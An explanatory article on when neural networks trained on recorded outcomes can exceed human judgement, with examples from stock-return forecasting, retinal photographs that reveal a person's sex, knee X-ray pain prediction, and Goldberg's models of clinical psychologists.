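# Can deep learning outperform humans on tasks humans cannot do consistently, such as predicting stock prices?

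## Learning from outcomes instead of human judgement

Deep learning trains a computer to do a task by giving it examples. It uses a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose output for a given input depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Each training example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the answer the network should produce. The training software measures the gap between the network's answer and the label, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the gap, and repeats this with more examples.

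A network can be trained on human labels or outcome labels. A human label is a person's judgement, such as "cat" for a photograph or a radiologist's grade for an X-ray. An outcome label comes from a recorded fact or a later event, such as a death, a sale, or the change in a share price over the following month. Many of deep learning's early successes, including image and speech recognition, relied on human labels, and the networks learned to do what the labellers could already do. Hardly anyone can forecast stock prices well, so a network that does so has to learn from what prices later did.

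In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Andrew Ng (2018) gives three reasons why tasks that people do well are easier to automate. First, people can supply accurate labels. Almost anyone can recognise a cat, for example. Second, engineers can use their own intuition to diagnose mistakes. If a speech recogniser writes "a pear of apples", a person knows at once that the word should be "pair", and can work out which information the system failed to use. Third, human performance gives engineers a target. If a system gets 10% of cases wrong and a person gets 2% wrong, the best possible error rate is at most 2%, so at least eight percentage points of the system's error are avoidable. Ng finds that having a reachable target speeds a team up considerably.

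Ng says labels are harder to get for tasks that people do badly, such as recommending a book, choosing an advertisement or predicting the stock market. Nobody can go through a database of customers and write down the "optimal" book for each one, though a bookseller can show people books and record what they buy. Intuition also fails on these tasks. In Ng's stock market example, almost no one can predict the market, so if an algorithm does no better than random guessing, its builders have little idea how to fix it. They also don't know what error rate to aim for, because there is no human baseline to show what is possible.

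Stock prices don't quite fit this list, because their labels are easy to get. Exchanges record every price, so each trading day produces a new return for every share without any annotator. The other two problems are as bad as Ng says. A model that gets the direction right 50.5% of the time might have a bug, lack the right data, or have found everything there is to find. Since no person gets 60% right, human performance can't rule out the last explanation.

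In the same passage Ng remarks that "Computers already surpass the performance of most people on these tasks", stock prediction included. That sits awkwardly beside a warning from François Chollet, the author of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. Chollet closes *Deep learning for timeseries*, a chapter of the second edition, by telling readers not to expect much if they try its techniques on share prices. Machine learning suits data in which the past is a good guide to the future, such as weather, electricity consumption or the number of people walking into a shop. Markets, Chollet writes, are different, and "looking in the rear-view mirror is a bad way to drive." Trading profits come from having data or insight that other traders lack, so well-known methods applied to public data are "effectively a dead end". (A milder version of the passage, in Goodreads' *Deep Learning with Python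 Quotes*, has only "a difficult endeavor".)

Ng and Chollet can both be right because they set different bars. Ng says almost nobody predicts the stock market, so surpassing most people there is a low bar, and he gives no figures for it. Chollet's bar is much higher: making money against everybody else who has the same data and software. His warning is argued from general principles, not from an experiment, and it leaves room for someone with unusual data or an unusual method.

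### How a network learns a pattern nobody can see

A network can learn from outcomes that look random to everyone who examines them, because training on those outcomes averages out the noise.

Let x stand for everything the model receives as input and y for the outcome. Then write

y = f(x) + noise

where f(x) is the average outcome among all cases with the input x, and the noise is whatever remains. This split involves no assumption about how the world works. *Regression*, a chapter of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, points out that it holds whether x causes y, y causes x, or neither causes the other. Because f(x) is the average, the noise averages zero at every x. It is also irreducible noise: no model, however large, could predict it from those inputs.

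Now suppose a network produces the forecast g(x), and its training penalises the squared error, (y − g(x))². Since y − g(x) equals the noise plus f(x) − g(x), squaring it gives three terms. One of them is twice the noise times f(x) − g(x), and it averages to zero because the noise does. That leaves

average squared error = average of noise² + average of (f(x) − g(x))²

The network can't change the noise term, so training can only shrink the other term, which is zero when g(x) = f(x). Training therefore moves the network towards f, even though nobody knows what f is.

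Suppose 1,000 trading days share exactly the same input, and the price rose on 532 of them and fell on 468. If a rise counts as +1 and a fall as −1, the single forecast with the lowest squared error is the average, 0.064. Its average squared error is about 0.996, compared with 1 for a forecast of zero. To a person looking through those days, rises and falls would appear evenly mixed, but the 0.4% drop in error is enough for training to move the forecast from zero to 0.064. If a rise counts as 1 and a fall as 0 instead, the average is 0.532, which is the probability of a rise. Networks can learn probabilities from yes-or-no events in this way.

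Real inputs almost never repeat exactly, so a network has to pool similar cases. Every method of fitting a curve to data does this, but methods differ in which cases they pool. A deep network learns from the data which cases to pool. This gives it an advantage over simpler methods, but a network with enough flexibility can also pool cases whose resemblance is accidental.

Engineers have used the averaging effect deliberately. *Noise2Noise* (2018) shows that a network can learn to clean up grainy images even when its training targets are also grainy. With unlimited data, it learns the same solution as it would from clean targets, as long as the noise averages zero. With limited data, some error remains, and its variance is that of the noise divided by the number of training examples, so four times the data halves the typical error. *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser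 Training* (2025) restates the result for computer graphics, again on the condition that the noise averages zero.

*Noise2Noise* also notes that a network trained to minimise the absolute error instead of the squared error recovers the median instead of the mean. This may make little difference for an image, but it can reverse the forecast for a share. If a share usually falls slightly and occasionally triples, its average return is positive and its median return is negative, so a network trained on squared error would forecast a gain and one trained on absolute error would forecast a loss.

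A neural network can learn to classify accurately even when most of its training labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. If the random labels fall evenly across the ten digits, about 11 of every 101 training images of a given digit have the correct label, and about 10 have each of the nine wrong labels. A lead of roughly one percentage point for the correct label was therefore enough for the network to learn the digits.

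The experiment is encouraging for learning from noisy outcomes, but predicting share prices is harder in two ways. Rolnick and colleagues found that the network needed a significantly larger dataset as the noise grew, and researchers can't generate more market history. The noise in the experiment was also only in the labels. Each handwritten digit still had a correct answer, so a network that has averaged the noise away can score close to 100%. With share prices, the noise is in the events themselves, so even a network that had learned f(x) perfectly would be wrong almost half the time.

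By the same algebra, if y is an expert's opinion, the network learns f(x), the average expert opinion. It can beat an individual expert because individual errors average out, but it inherits any mistake that the experts share. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue more broadly that, for agents that learn by trial and error, relying on human prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because an agent cannot discover strategies that its human raters undervalue. They want agents to learn from signals that arise in the world, and they list profit and stocks among the candidates. People can still supply such signals. In Silver and Sutton's account, a patient's report of headache pain measures a consequence, whereas a doctor's opinion of a proposed treatment is a judgement made in advance.

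### Conditions for learning from outcomes

Learning from outcomes means that human accuracy no longer limits a network, but it does not guarantee that the network will come close to human accuracy. The averaging argument holds only if the inputs contain some information about the outcome, there are plenty of examples, the future resembles the past, and the outcome measures what people want.

A network can learn to predict outcomes only if its inputs contain information about them. *Deep Learning with Python* tells engineers to treat this as a hypothesis, and gives predicting a stock's price from its recent history as a case where it is probably false. If the best prediction is the same for every input, a perfect network would learn to output a constant.

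Chollet's worked example shows how much accuracy depends on the inputs. The task is to predict the temperature 24 hours ahead at a weather station in Jena, Germany, from five days of readings at that station. The labels are later thermometer readings, so they involve no human judgement. Guessing that tomorrow will be as warm as right now gives an average error of 2.62 degrees Celsius on the test data. A convolutional network, a design that works well on images, did worse than that kind of guess on the data used for comparing models. The best network in the chapter, a recurrent one that processes the readings in order, reduced the test error by 8.8%, to 2.39 degrees. Chollet thinks about 10% is the most anyone is likely to get from this dataset. The weather is much more predictable than that, but tomorrow's temperature in Jena depends on today's conditions across the surrounding region, which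 a single station does not measure. Errors that no model can remove with one set of inputs can be removable with a better set, which is why trading firms might pay for data that others lack.

People easily underestimate how many examples it takes to learn a faint signal. In an example from *Regression*, the true pattern is a tiny wave, 1 + 0.01 sin(100x), plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A statistician who knows that the pattern is a wave and estimates its height from 100 data points gets a typical error of 0.51 on new data. One who ignores x and predicts the average gets 0.50. Using the right formula makes the forecasts worse because the estimated height is mostly noise. By a rough calculation, the formula would need about 5,000 data points to do as well as the average.

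Forecasters usually express this with R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a forecast explains. It equals 1 minus the forecast's average squared error divided by the average squared error of always predicting the mean. A perfect forecast of a noiseless outcome has an R² of 100%, and predicting the mean has an R² of zero. On new data R² can be negative, as it was for the statistician with the wave. In ordinary linear regression, each coefficient estimated from n examples adds about 1/n of the noise variance to the average squared error on new data. If the true pattern explains 1% of the variation, a model with 100 inputs therefore needs about 10,000 examples just to match the accuracy of predicting the mean. Neural networks have far more weights than that. Counting weights overstates the problem because engineers constrain the networks in various ways, but those constraints don't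 eliminate it.

Finance has few examples to learn from. AQR, an investment firm that trades with statistical models, describes return prediction as a small-data problem in *Machine Learning Why Finance Is Different*, because data accumulates only as time passes and researchers cannot generate more. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) argues that when data is limited, a model's R² on new data systematically understates how predictable the outcome is, since part of the shortfall is the model's own estimation error. It derives a lower bound on that gap and concludes that the results "overturn the conventional view that return predictability is negligible". If so, a poor score is weak evidence that markets contain no pattern, but a trader still can't act on a pattern that the available data is too small to reveal.

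Averages over old cases also only help if new cases come from the same f. Chollet gives the example of credit card fraud, where patterns change almost daily because the criminals adapt. Market patterns change too, because traders who find one tend to make it disappear by trading on it. AQR contrasts this with image recognition, where cats don't start turning into dogs once an algorithm gets good at recognising cats.

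The last condition is that the label should measure what we want to predict. Ng's bookseller wants to know the best book for each customer, but it records only what the customer bought from the books the site chose to display. Similarly, a lender learns whether people repay only if it approved their loans. These distortions are systematic, so averaging does not remove them. A share's return is a cleaner label than most, but a trader cares about what is left after trading costs. A network that forecasts raw returns may concentrate on small, thinly traded shares, where those costs are highest.

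Nobody can tell whether a learned market pattern is real by looking at it, so it has to be tested. The economist Gary Smith writes in *Be Wary of Black-Box Trading Algorithms* that trading algorithms are efficient at discovering patterns but "utterly useless in judging whether the discovered patterns are meaningful". The usual safeguard is an out-of-sample test, which uses data that the model did not see in training and that nobody used to choose the model. People tend to break the second condition. If a researcher tries 100 worthless trading rules on the same data, about five will pass a test at the usual 5% level, and the best of them will look excellent. Ng therefore recommends two separate sets, a development set for comparing ideas and a test set that influences no decisions.

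With forecasts, the test data should also come later than the training data. Chollet trains the temperature models on the first half of the record, compares them on the next quarter of it and tests them on the last quarter. Each input must also have been available at the moment of the forecast, or the test has look-ahead bias. A chart in course slides by Osterrieder (2025) illustrates how trading models usually do worse on new data. One model had a Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of that return) of 2.8 on its training data, which would be excellent, but −0.3 on new data.

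### A forecast that is right 53% of the time

It helps to work out what a faint pattern would look like to a person. Suppose a forecaster has learned f(x) perfectly, and f(x) explains 1% of the variation in monthly returns. An R² of 1% means a correlation of 0.1 between forecast and outcome, since R² here is the correlation squared. Suppose also that both follow the normal bell curve and centre on zero. The chance that the forecast gets the direction right is then

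1/2 + arcsin(0.1)/π ≈ 0.532

or 53.2%. That is the best anyone could do with those inputs.

It would take about 160 years of monthly calls to tell this forecaster from someone flipping a coin. After n independent calls, luck alone typically moves a coin-flipper's success rate by about 0.5/√n in either direction. The standard 5% test requires a result at least 1.96 times that far from one half. For the forecaster to pass 80% of the time, the true edge of 3.2 percentage points has to be about 2.8 times the typical movement, which takes roughly 1,900 calls.

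Over the 360 monthly calls of a thirty-year career, the perfect forecaster would average 11 or 12 more correct calls than chance. Luck routinely shifts the total by nine or ten, so a coin-flipper would finish with the better record nearly one time in five. Scoring the size of each move as well as its direction reduces the number of calls needed to tell skill from luck to about 780, which would still take 65 years.

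This is only the time needed to check a rule that somebody already has. Discovering the rule from experience is harder, because a person has to distinguish it from many others that have done about as well by luck, with feedback once a month and an imperfect memory. It is hard to see how even a talented person could learn such a pattern by practice.

The pattern could still be useful to an investor. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5%, betting in the direction of the forecast would earn about 0.4% a month on average, before costs.

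A model can shorten the wait considerably by learning from many shares at once. A thousand shares produce 12,000 monthly returns a year, so two months would supply the 1,900 calls if the returns were independent. But they are far from independent, because most shares rise and fall with the market. If the success of any two calls had a correlation of 0.1, a thousand calls in the same month would carry about as much information as ten independent ones, and the wait would be 16 years. Forecasting which shares will do better than others, instead of which will rise, removes much of the common movement and recovers some of the lost information.

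The example's comparison with coin-flipping is right only if rises and falls are equally common. If a market rises in 60% of months, saying "up" every time scores 60%, and a model with 55% accuracy does worse than that. Chollet makes the same point about any dataset in which one answer dominates. In his example, 90% of cases belong to class A, so a classifier has to exceed 90% accuracy to be impressive.

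### What it means to outperform humans

Even on tasks that people do well, "human-level" performance depends on which people are measured. Ng imagines an X-ray diagnosis task on which a person with a little training makes 15% errors, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a small team of doctors who discuss each image 2%. Ng would use the team's 2% as the benchmark because it is closest to the best achievable error rate. A system with 8% errors would make fewer errors than the junior doctor but far more than the team, so it could accurately be reported as either better or worse than doctors.

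For stock prices, "outperform humans" has three meanings that people often run together.

The weakest sense of outperforming humans is doing better than a typical person. Ng claims that deep learning can do this, and the claim is believable, partly because the typical person forecasts poorly. Ng also lists tasks where machines have passed people in this sense, such as predicting film ratings, estimating delivery times and deciding on loan applications. All three have outcomes that someone can record. Ng expects progress to slow once a system passes people, since engineers can no longer find many examples where a person is right and the system is wrong.

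A tougher standard is to outperform the best experts, which for shares would mean professional investors with long records. The arithmetic above makes this comparison difficult. Among thousands of professionals, some will have outstanding records by luck, and thirty years of monthly results may not be enough to show which ones. A fair comparison would require choosing the experts by their earlier results and scoring them on later ones, as in an out-of-sample test of a model.

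The hardest standard is doing better than the market price. A share's price already combines the views of everyone who trades it, including the best experts using computers, weighted by the money behind each view. The efficient market hypothesis, which the economist Eugene Fama set out in 1970, is the claim that prices reflect available information, so nobody can use that information to earn excess returns. Its weak form covers past prices and trading volumes, its semi-strong form covers all public information, and its strong form covers even inside information. Osterrieder notes that evidence has ruled out the strong form.

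"Excess" in that definition means above the normal reward for taking risk. If risky shares earn more on average because investors demand to be paid for holding them, a network could learn to pick out risky shares and forecast their returns with a positive R², and this would not contradict the hypothesis. Part of the predictability that *Limits To (Machine) Learning* reports could come from such rewards for risk.

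The market standard has no real counterpart in medicine or weather forecasting. A network that reads X-rays better than any radiologist remains useful even if every hospital buys a copy, whereas one that forecasts share prices better than any analyst earns an excess return only until the price adjusts to its forecast.

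## Telling a person's sex from a photograph of the retina

Several research groups have trained neural networks to tell from a photograph of the back of an eye whether it belongs to a man or a woman. Ophthalmologists did not know that these photographs revealed a person's sex. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), 26 ophthalmologists tried to pick the man's eye from pairs of photographs and were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. The skill has no medical use, since a patient's record already gives their sex, but it shows that a network can find a pattern experts did not know existed.

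A fundus photograph is a colour picture of the inside back surface of the eye, taken through the pupil. It shows the retina, the light-sensitive layer, with blood vessels branching across it from the optic disc, a pale oval where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The macula, to one side of the disc, provides sharp central vision, and its centre is the fovea. Doctors have looked at living retinas since the mid-1800s. Before 2018 they could recognise diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage from diabetes), glaucoma, macular degeneration and some effects of high blood pressure. But predicting sex was "previously inconceivable to those who spent their careers looking at retinas", according to *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021).

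### The first network

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, showed that deep learning can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. The team, mostly from Google, published the work in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018. They trained on 1.78 million photographs of 284,335 people from UK Biobank, a study of British volunteers who joined between the ages of 40 and 69, and EyePACS, an American service that screens people with diabetes for eye disease.

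The outcome labels came from people's records. In UK Biobank the entry came from a central registry, though some participants later updated it.

The network had 22 million weights, enough to memorise many accidental details. To limit this, Poplin and colleagues set aside some photographs and ended training when accuracy on them stopped improving. They also averaged the predictions of ten networks. They tested the averaged predictions on 12,026 other UK Biobank participants and 999 other EyePACS patients. For sex, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.97 in both groups.

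AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to about 91% accuracy in labeling single photographs. Some later papers misquote it as 97% accuracy.

### Other hospitals and diseased eyes

Korot and colleagues repeated the experiment without writing any code. They gave 173,819 UK Biobank photographs to a Google service that designs and trains networks automatically, and the resulting network reached an AUC of 0.93. It identified the person's sex correctly in 86.5% of photographs from a later period than the training set.

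Accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, mostly because of diseased eyes. The network got only 69.4% right among the 108 photographs in which disease affected the fovea, and 85.4% right among the other 144, almost the same as in UK Biobank. With so few photographs, the margin of error on that last figure is about six percentage points, so the change of hospital may also have reduced accuracy. This was also an easy test of whether the network works on new data, since both sets of patients were British and both cameras came from the same manufacturer.

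UK Biobank's volunteers were mostly healthy, so the network had little chance to learn how sex shows in a damaged retina, but this doesn't seem to be the whole problem. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) used 135,667 photographs from a university eye clinic in Bern, Switzerland, with every disease and every level of image quality, and reached an AUC of only 0.80 and 73% accuracy.

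The Bern network was trained and tested on patients from the same clinic, so its lower score can't be a failure to transfer. It had fewer training photographs than Poplin's, which probably lowered its score, but many of the photographs also contained less information. Munk and colleagues checked 260 predictions by hand and found that the network was right 70% of the time when the optic disc and macula were visible, and in 25 of 54 cases when they were not.

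Switching to optical coherence tomography (OCT), which scans the retina in depth, recovered much of the lost accuracy. A network that used OCT scans reached an AUC of 0.90 on the Bern clinic's patients, or 0.95 when the scans showed no disease.

Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, trained a network on photographs of Singapore residents aged 40 and over. It reached an AUC of 0.87 from a single photograph and 0.94 when they combined each person's photographs. Age made a difference, as it had in Bern. The combined AUC was 0.96 for people under 65 and 0.90 for older people.

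Accuracy therefore depends on the patients as well as the network. A hospital would get less than 86.5% accuracy from Korot's network if half its patients had foveal disease.

### What differs between men's and women's eyes

In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020) compared men's and women's retinas using measurements that ophthalmologists already understood. They photographed the right eyes of 112 healthy young volunteers in Japan and measured the colour around the optic disc, the shape of the disc and the paths of the main vessels. The men's retinas were redder, while the women's were greener and bluer. An artery above the macula also ran closer to it in women.

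A simple formula that combined these measurements reached an AUC of 0.78. A random forest, which is more flexible, reached 0.79 with the same measurements, which suggests that the missing information is in features that nobody measured. Delavari and colleagues caution that the Japanese team tested about 40 measurements on one small sample without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

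The anatomical cause of the colour difference is also unsettled. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that women's retinas look greener and bluer partly because they are thicker. But *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* (2026) reports that women's retinas are thinner across the whole macula, even after adjusting for eye length.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) published a reply under the same title. They trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs, and it reached 82.9% accuracy. They then covered small parts of each picture with a grey square to see which parts most affected the network's answer. In 80% of the 120 photographs they examined, the area around the optic disc had a strong effect. They noticed that the angles between the main vessels there differed between men and women.

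Dieck and colleagues also tested a genetic explanation. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might leave a patchwork pattern in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome, so they can't have this patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so the researchers rejected the explanation.

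The researchers put a quiz online to see whether people could learn the task. It explained the vessel angles, gave 50 practice photographs with feedback, and then tested people on 50 more. The 210 participants averaged 54%, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else. The top scores were around 70%, but this isn't good evidence of talent, because if 210 people answered 50 questions by flipping coins, we'd expect the best score to be nearly 70% too.

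Delavari and colleagues had more success. They used software that alters a photograph until a network rates it as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc, and from these pictures the researchers listed 14 possible differences between real men's and women's eyes. Nine showed up in a set of 100 photographs, but only five of those held in a fresh set of 400. Men had a greater total length of vessels, more junctions, more branches, more vessel cover in the upper retina on the temple side, and a darker area around the disc.

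Even the differences that held up in the second set were smaller there. Men and women differed in their number of vessel junctions by 0.98 standard deviations in the first set but by only 0.30 in the second. With a difference of 0.30, someone comparing the junction counts of a man and a woman would correctly pick the man about 58% of the time.

The researchers then taught these features to the 26 ophthalmologists and to 31 people with no experience of fundus photographs. Training took about 15 minutes. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 65.9% and the other group's from 52.0% to 66.2%, so experience with retinas gave no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to sexing day-old chicks, which seems to require long experience until someone points out what to look for.

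Because the participants chose between a man and a woman, their accuracy can be compared with an AUC. The study's own network, trained on only 3,306 photographs, scored 0.66 and 0.73 on its two test sets, so 15 minutes of teaching brought people roughly level with it. But they remained far below the 0.97 of Poplin's network, and nobody has yet turned the rest of what that network detects into rules a person can apply. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* reports that a formula based on measured features correctly identifies the sex of 80.4% of adults over 40.

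### Could the network be using the camera or the clinic?

A network can score well by using a feature that happens to correlate with the label in its data, which researchers call shortcut learning. For example, if one clinic treated mostly women and its camera tinted every picture slightly, a network could learn to detect the tint and appear to recognise women's eyes.

Medical photographs contain such cues. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a method that generates images to show which features influence a classifier. In photographs of the outside of the eye, the method showed that eye make-up was associated with predictions of low haemoglobin. Some ophthalmologists wondered, not very seriously, whether traces of mascara or eyelashes also explained Poplin's result.

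The camera and the clinic are poor explanations for that result because neither predicts sex well enough. UK Biobank used one model of camera for everyone, and 45% of the people in Poplin's UK Biobank test set were men. A network could get an AUC of 0.97 from the camera alone only if some cameras were used almost entirely on men and others almost entirely on women.

The Singapore study is an even better test. It drew a random sample of residents from each of three ethnic groups, photographed everyone with the same model of camera and took their sex from their identity cards. The network's performance also depended on which part of the eye was in view. Its AUC was only 0.69 among 649 photographs that missed the optic disc, even though a tint would have been just as visible in them.

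A network could also use disease as a shortcut, since men and women get some eye diseases at different rates. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) tested this with 2,967 photographs of patients, all with diabetic retinopathy. The researchers matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and blood sugar, as Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* explains. Their network still predicted sex at least as well as earlier networks trained on similarly small sets.

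These tests can't rule out a cue that correlates with sex at every hospital. For example, men's eyes were nearly a millimetre longer than women's in Yamashita's sample, and the length of an eye affects how large its features look in a photograph. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) found that the performance of several pretrained networks changed when researchers standardised how much of the retina each picture showed and where the retina sat in the frame. A network that relied on eye size would predict sex at any hospital but reveal little about the retina itself.

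### Why this task suits a network

Recorded sex is rarely wrong, which makes it a more reliable label than the many medical grades that doctors disagree about. In Korot's test set, the recorded sex differed from the genetic test result for one photograph, and the network predicted the genetic sex.

The signal is also strong. About 15 photographs would be enough to distinguish a network with 86.5% accuracy from coin flipping, while a share forecaster who is right 53% of the time would need about 1,900 monthly forecasts. The relation between the retina and sex stays the same over time, so Korot's network could learn from older photographs and work on newer ones.

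The human competition was also weak, because ophthalmologists meet their patients and had no reason to practise guessing a patient's sex from a photograph. After Poplin's team showed that retinal photographs contain information about sex, Yamashita's team found some of that information using 112 eyes and a simple formula. Investors, by contrast, have spent generations searching price records for patterns.

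Poplin's team had much less of an advantage when they used the same photographs to predict the future. They trained a network to forecast which UK Biobank participants would have a heart attack or another major cardiovascular event within five years. Only 631 such events had occurred, and the network's AUC was 0.70. SCORE, a standard European risk calculator that uses factors such as age, smoking and blood pressure, had an AUC of 0.72. Adding the network's forecast to SCORE did not improve its AUC.

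## Reading knee X-rays by patients' pain instead of doctors' grades

Nobody had graded retinal photographs for sex before Poplin's team trained a network on them, so there were no expert labels to compare with the recorded ones. Knee X-rays can have both an expert label, the radiologist's grade of the arthritis, and a recorded one, the patient's report of how much the knee hurts. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* warns that training on clinicians' assessments limits a model to clinicians' current performance. Its example of a better approach is a 2021 study of knee X-rays by Pierson and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*.

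The study began with an unexplained difference in pain from osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down joints. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than white patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may make the same damage hurt more, or the grade may not reflect all of the damage. The answer affects treatment, because knee replacement can only address causes inside the knee.

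### Two labels for the same X-ray

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. Pierson's team used X-rays from 4,172 participants, taken at up to five visits over four years. Each knee at each visit counted as one observation, for a total of 36,369.

The human label was the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe). Radiologists assign it based on visible signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. It dates from the 1950s, and its developers worked with white British patients.

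The outcome label came from a questionnaire about pain during activities such as straightening the knee, scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The score is still a person's report, but it measures a consequence, like the headache in Silver and Sutton's example, rather than an expert's opinion. Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients on average, about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

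The researchers trained a convolutional network to predict the pain score from the X-ray alone. They built it with data from 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295, whom they had set aside before starting any analysis. To compare its predictions fairly with the radiologists' grades, they converted each grade into the pain score that best matched it in the training data.

| | Radiologists' grade | Network's prediction |
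|---|---|---|
| Variation in pain explained (R²) | 10% | 16% |
| Racial gap in pain accounted for | 9% | 43% |
| Income gap accounted for | 16% | 32% |
| Education gap accounted for | 8% | 30% |

The racial figures come from comparing Black and non-Black patients whose knees were rated equally bad. Comparing patients with the same grade reduced the racial gap only from 10.6 points to 9.7, while comparing patients with the same network prediction reduced it to 6.1. Radiologists' readings of MRI scans, available for about a fifth of the observations, explained the gap no better than the grade did. In that group, they accounted for 2% of the gap, compared with 52% for the network's reading of the X-rays.

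So the grade does miss something in the knee that is more common in Black patients. More than half of the racial gap remained, though, so *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* overstates the result when it says the model "eliminated" the disparity. The network also left 84% of the variation in pain unexplained. Some of that variation probably can't be predicted from an X-ray alone, because pain also depends on things outside the knee.

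### Could the network have recognised race instead of damage?

A network that could detect a patient's race from an X-ray might predict more pain for every Black patient without finding anything wrong with the knee. Among other checks for this shortcut, the researchers controlled for race, income and education, and the network's predictions still tracked pain. The predictions were also more accurate than the doctors' grades within each group, Black patients and non-Black patients.

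These checks show that the predictions contain real information about pain, but part of the 43% could still come from signs of race in the X-rays rather than signs of damage. The team also retrained the network without any Black patients, so it couldn't learn that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on mixed groups of the same size averaged 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers credit the difference to diversity in the training data, and it makes sense that a network would need to train on Black patients' X-rays to learn what hurts in their knees. But the networks trained on mixed groups could also have used signs of race to predict pain, which could explain part of the difference.

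The network also predicted pain at sites it had not trained on, so it was not just picking up the habits of one clinic. When the team trained it on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site, the average R² was 13%, still above the grade's 10%. Among patients with the same pain at the first visit, those whose predicted pain was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain later.

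Nobody knows which features the network uses. The radiologists recorded 19 features, including the grade, which together explained 73% of the variation in the network's predictions. Controlling for all 19 hardly changed the relation between the predictions and pain, so the network was not simply giving those features better weights.

### Why copying the grade would miss the signal

Pierson's team also trained a similar network to predict the radiologists' grades, to check that their methods worked. Its predictions matched those grades closely, with an R² of 87%.

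Suppose two X-rays would both get a grade of 2, but one also shows a mark that is associated with pain and plays no part in grading. A network trained on grades would learn to ignore the mark because it doesn't affect the grade. Training on more X-rays would only bring the network's predictions closer to the doctors' grades. If the predictions matched the grades perfectly, they would explain about as much of the variation in pain as the grades do, which is 10%.

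It might explain slightly more, because a network can output values between the whole-number grades. The researchers tested how much this helps by sorting their pain predictions into five groups of the same sizes as the five grades. R² fell only from 16% to 15%, so nearly all of the improvement came from ranking the knees differently.

The radiologists' labels were still useful. The team trained the main network to predict the 19 recorded features as well as pain, hoping this would guide it towards medically meaningful parts of the X-ray. Human labels can help a network in this way as long as its main target is the outcome.

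### How a copy can beat the expert

A model that imitates an expert can be more accurate than the expert, so "ceiling" is slightly too strong a word for the limit on imitation. Goldberg (1970) showed this in *Man Versus Model of Man* with 29 clinical psychologists and a formula simple enough to work out by hand.

The psychologists judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, using only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg then fitted a formula that predicted that psychologist's ratings from a weighted sum of the 11 scores, without using the patients' real diagnoses. Even so, 25 of the 29 formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were modeled on. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate in 72%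 of the comparisons.

A formula helps because people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same scores differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer. The cost is that a linear formula throws away any insight that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg's equations separate these effects:

judge's accuracy = formula's accuracy × R + insight

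Accuracy here is the correlation with the real diagnoses, and R is the correlation between the formula's output and the judge's ratings. For the typical psychologist, the formula's accuracy was 0.31 and R was 0.77. If every departure from the formula had been noise, the psychologist's accuracy would have been about 0.24. It was 0.28, so the departures contained some insight, but not enough to make up for the noise.

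The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings was even more accurate, at 0.35. A formula fitted to that average scored 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the noise and the formula could only lose some of the psychologists' insight.

Another possible explanation is that the formulas succeed because they are linear, and owe little to the psychologists' expertise. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argues that even linear formulas with random weights are superior to real judges. In Goldberg's data, though, the choice of psychologist did matter, as the formulas' accuracy ranged from 0.16 to 0.43.

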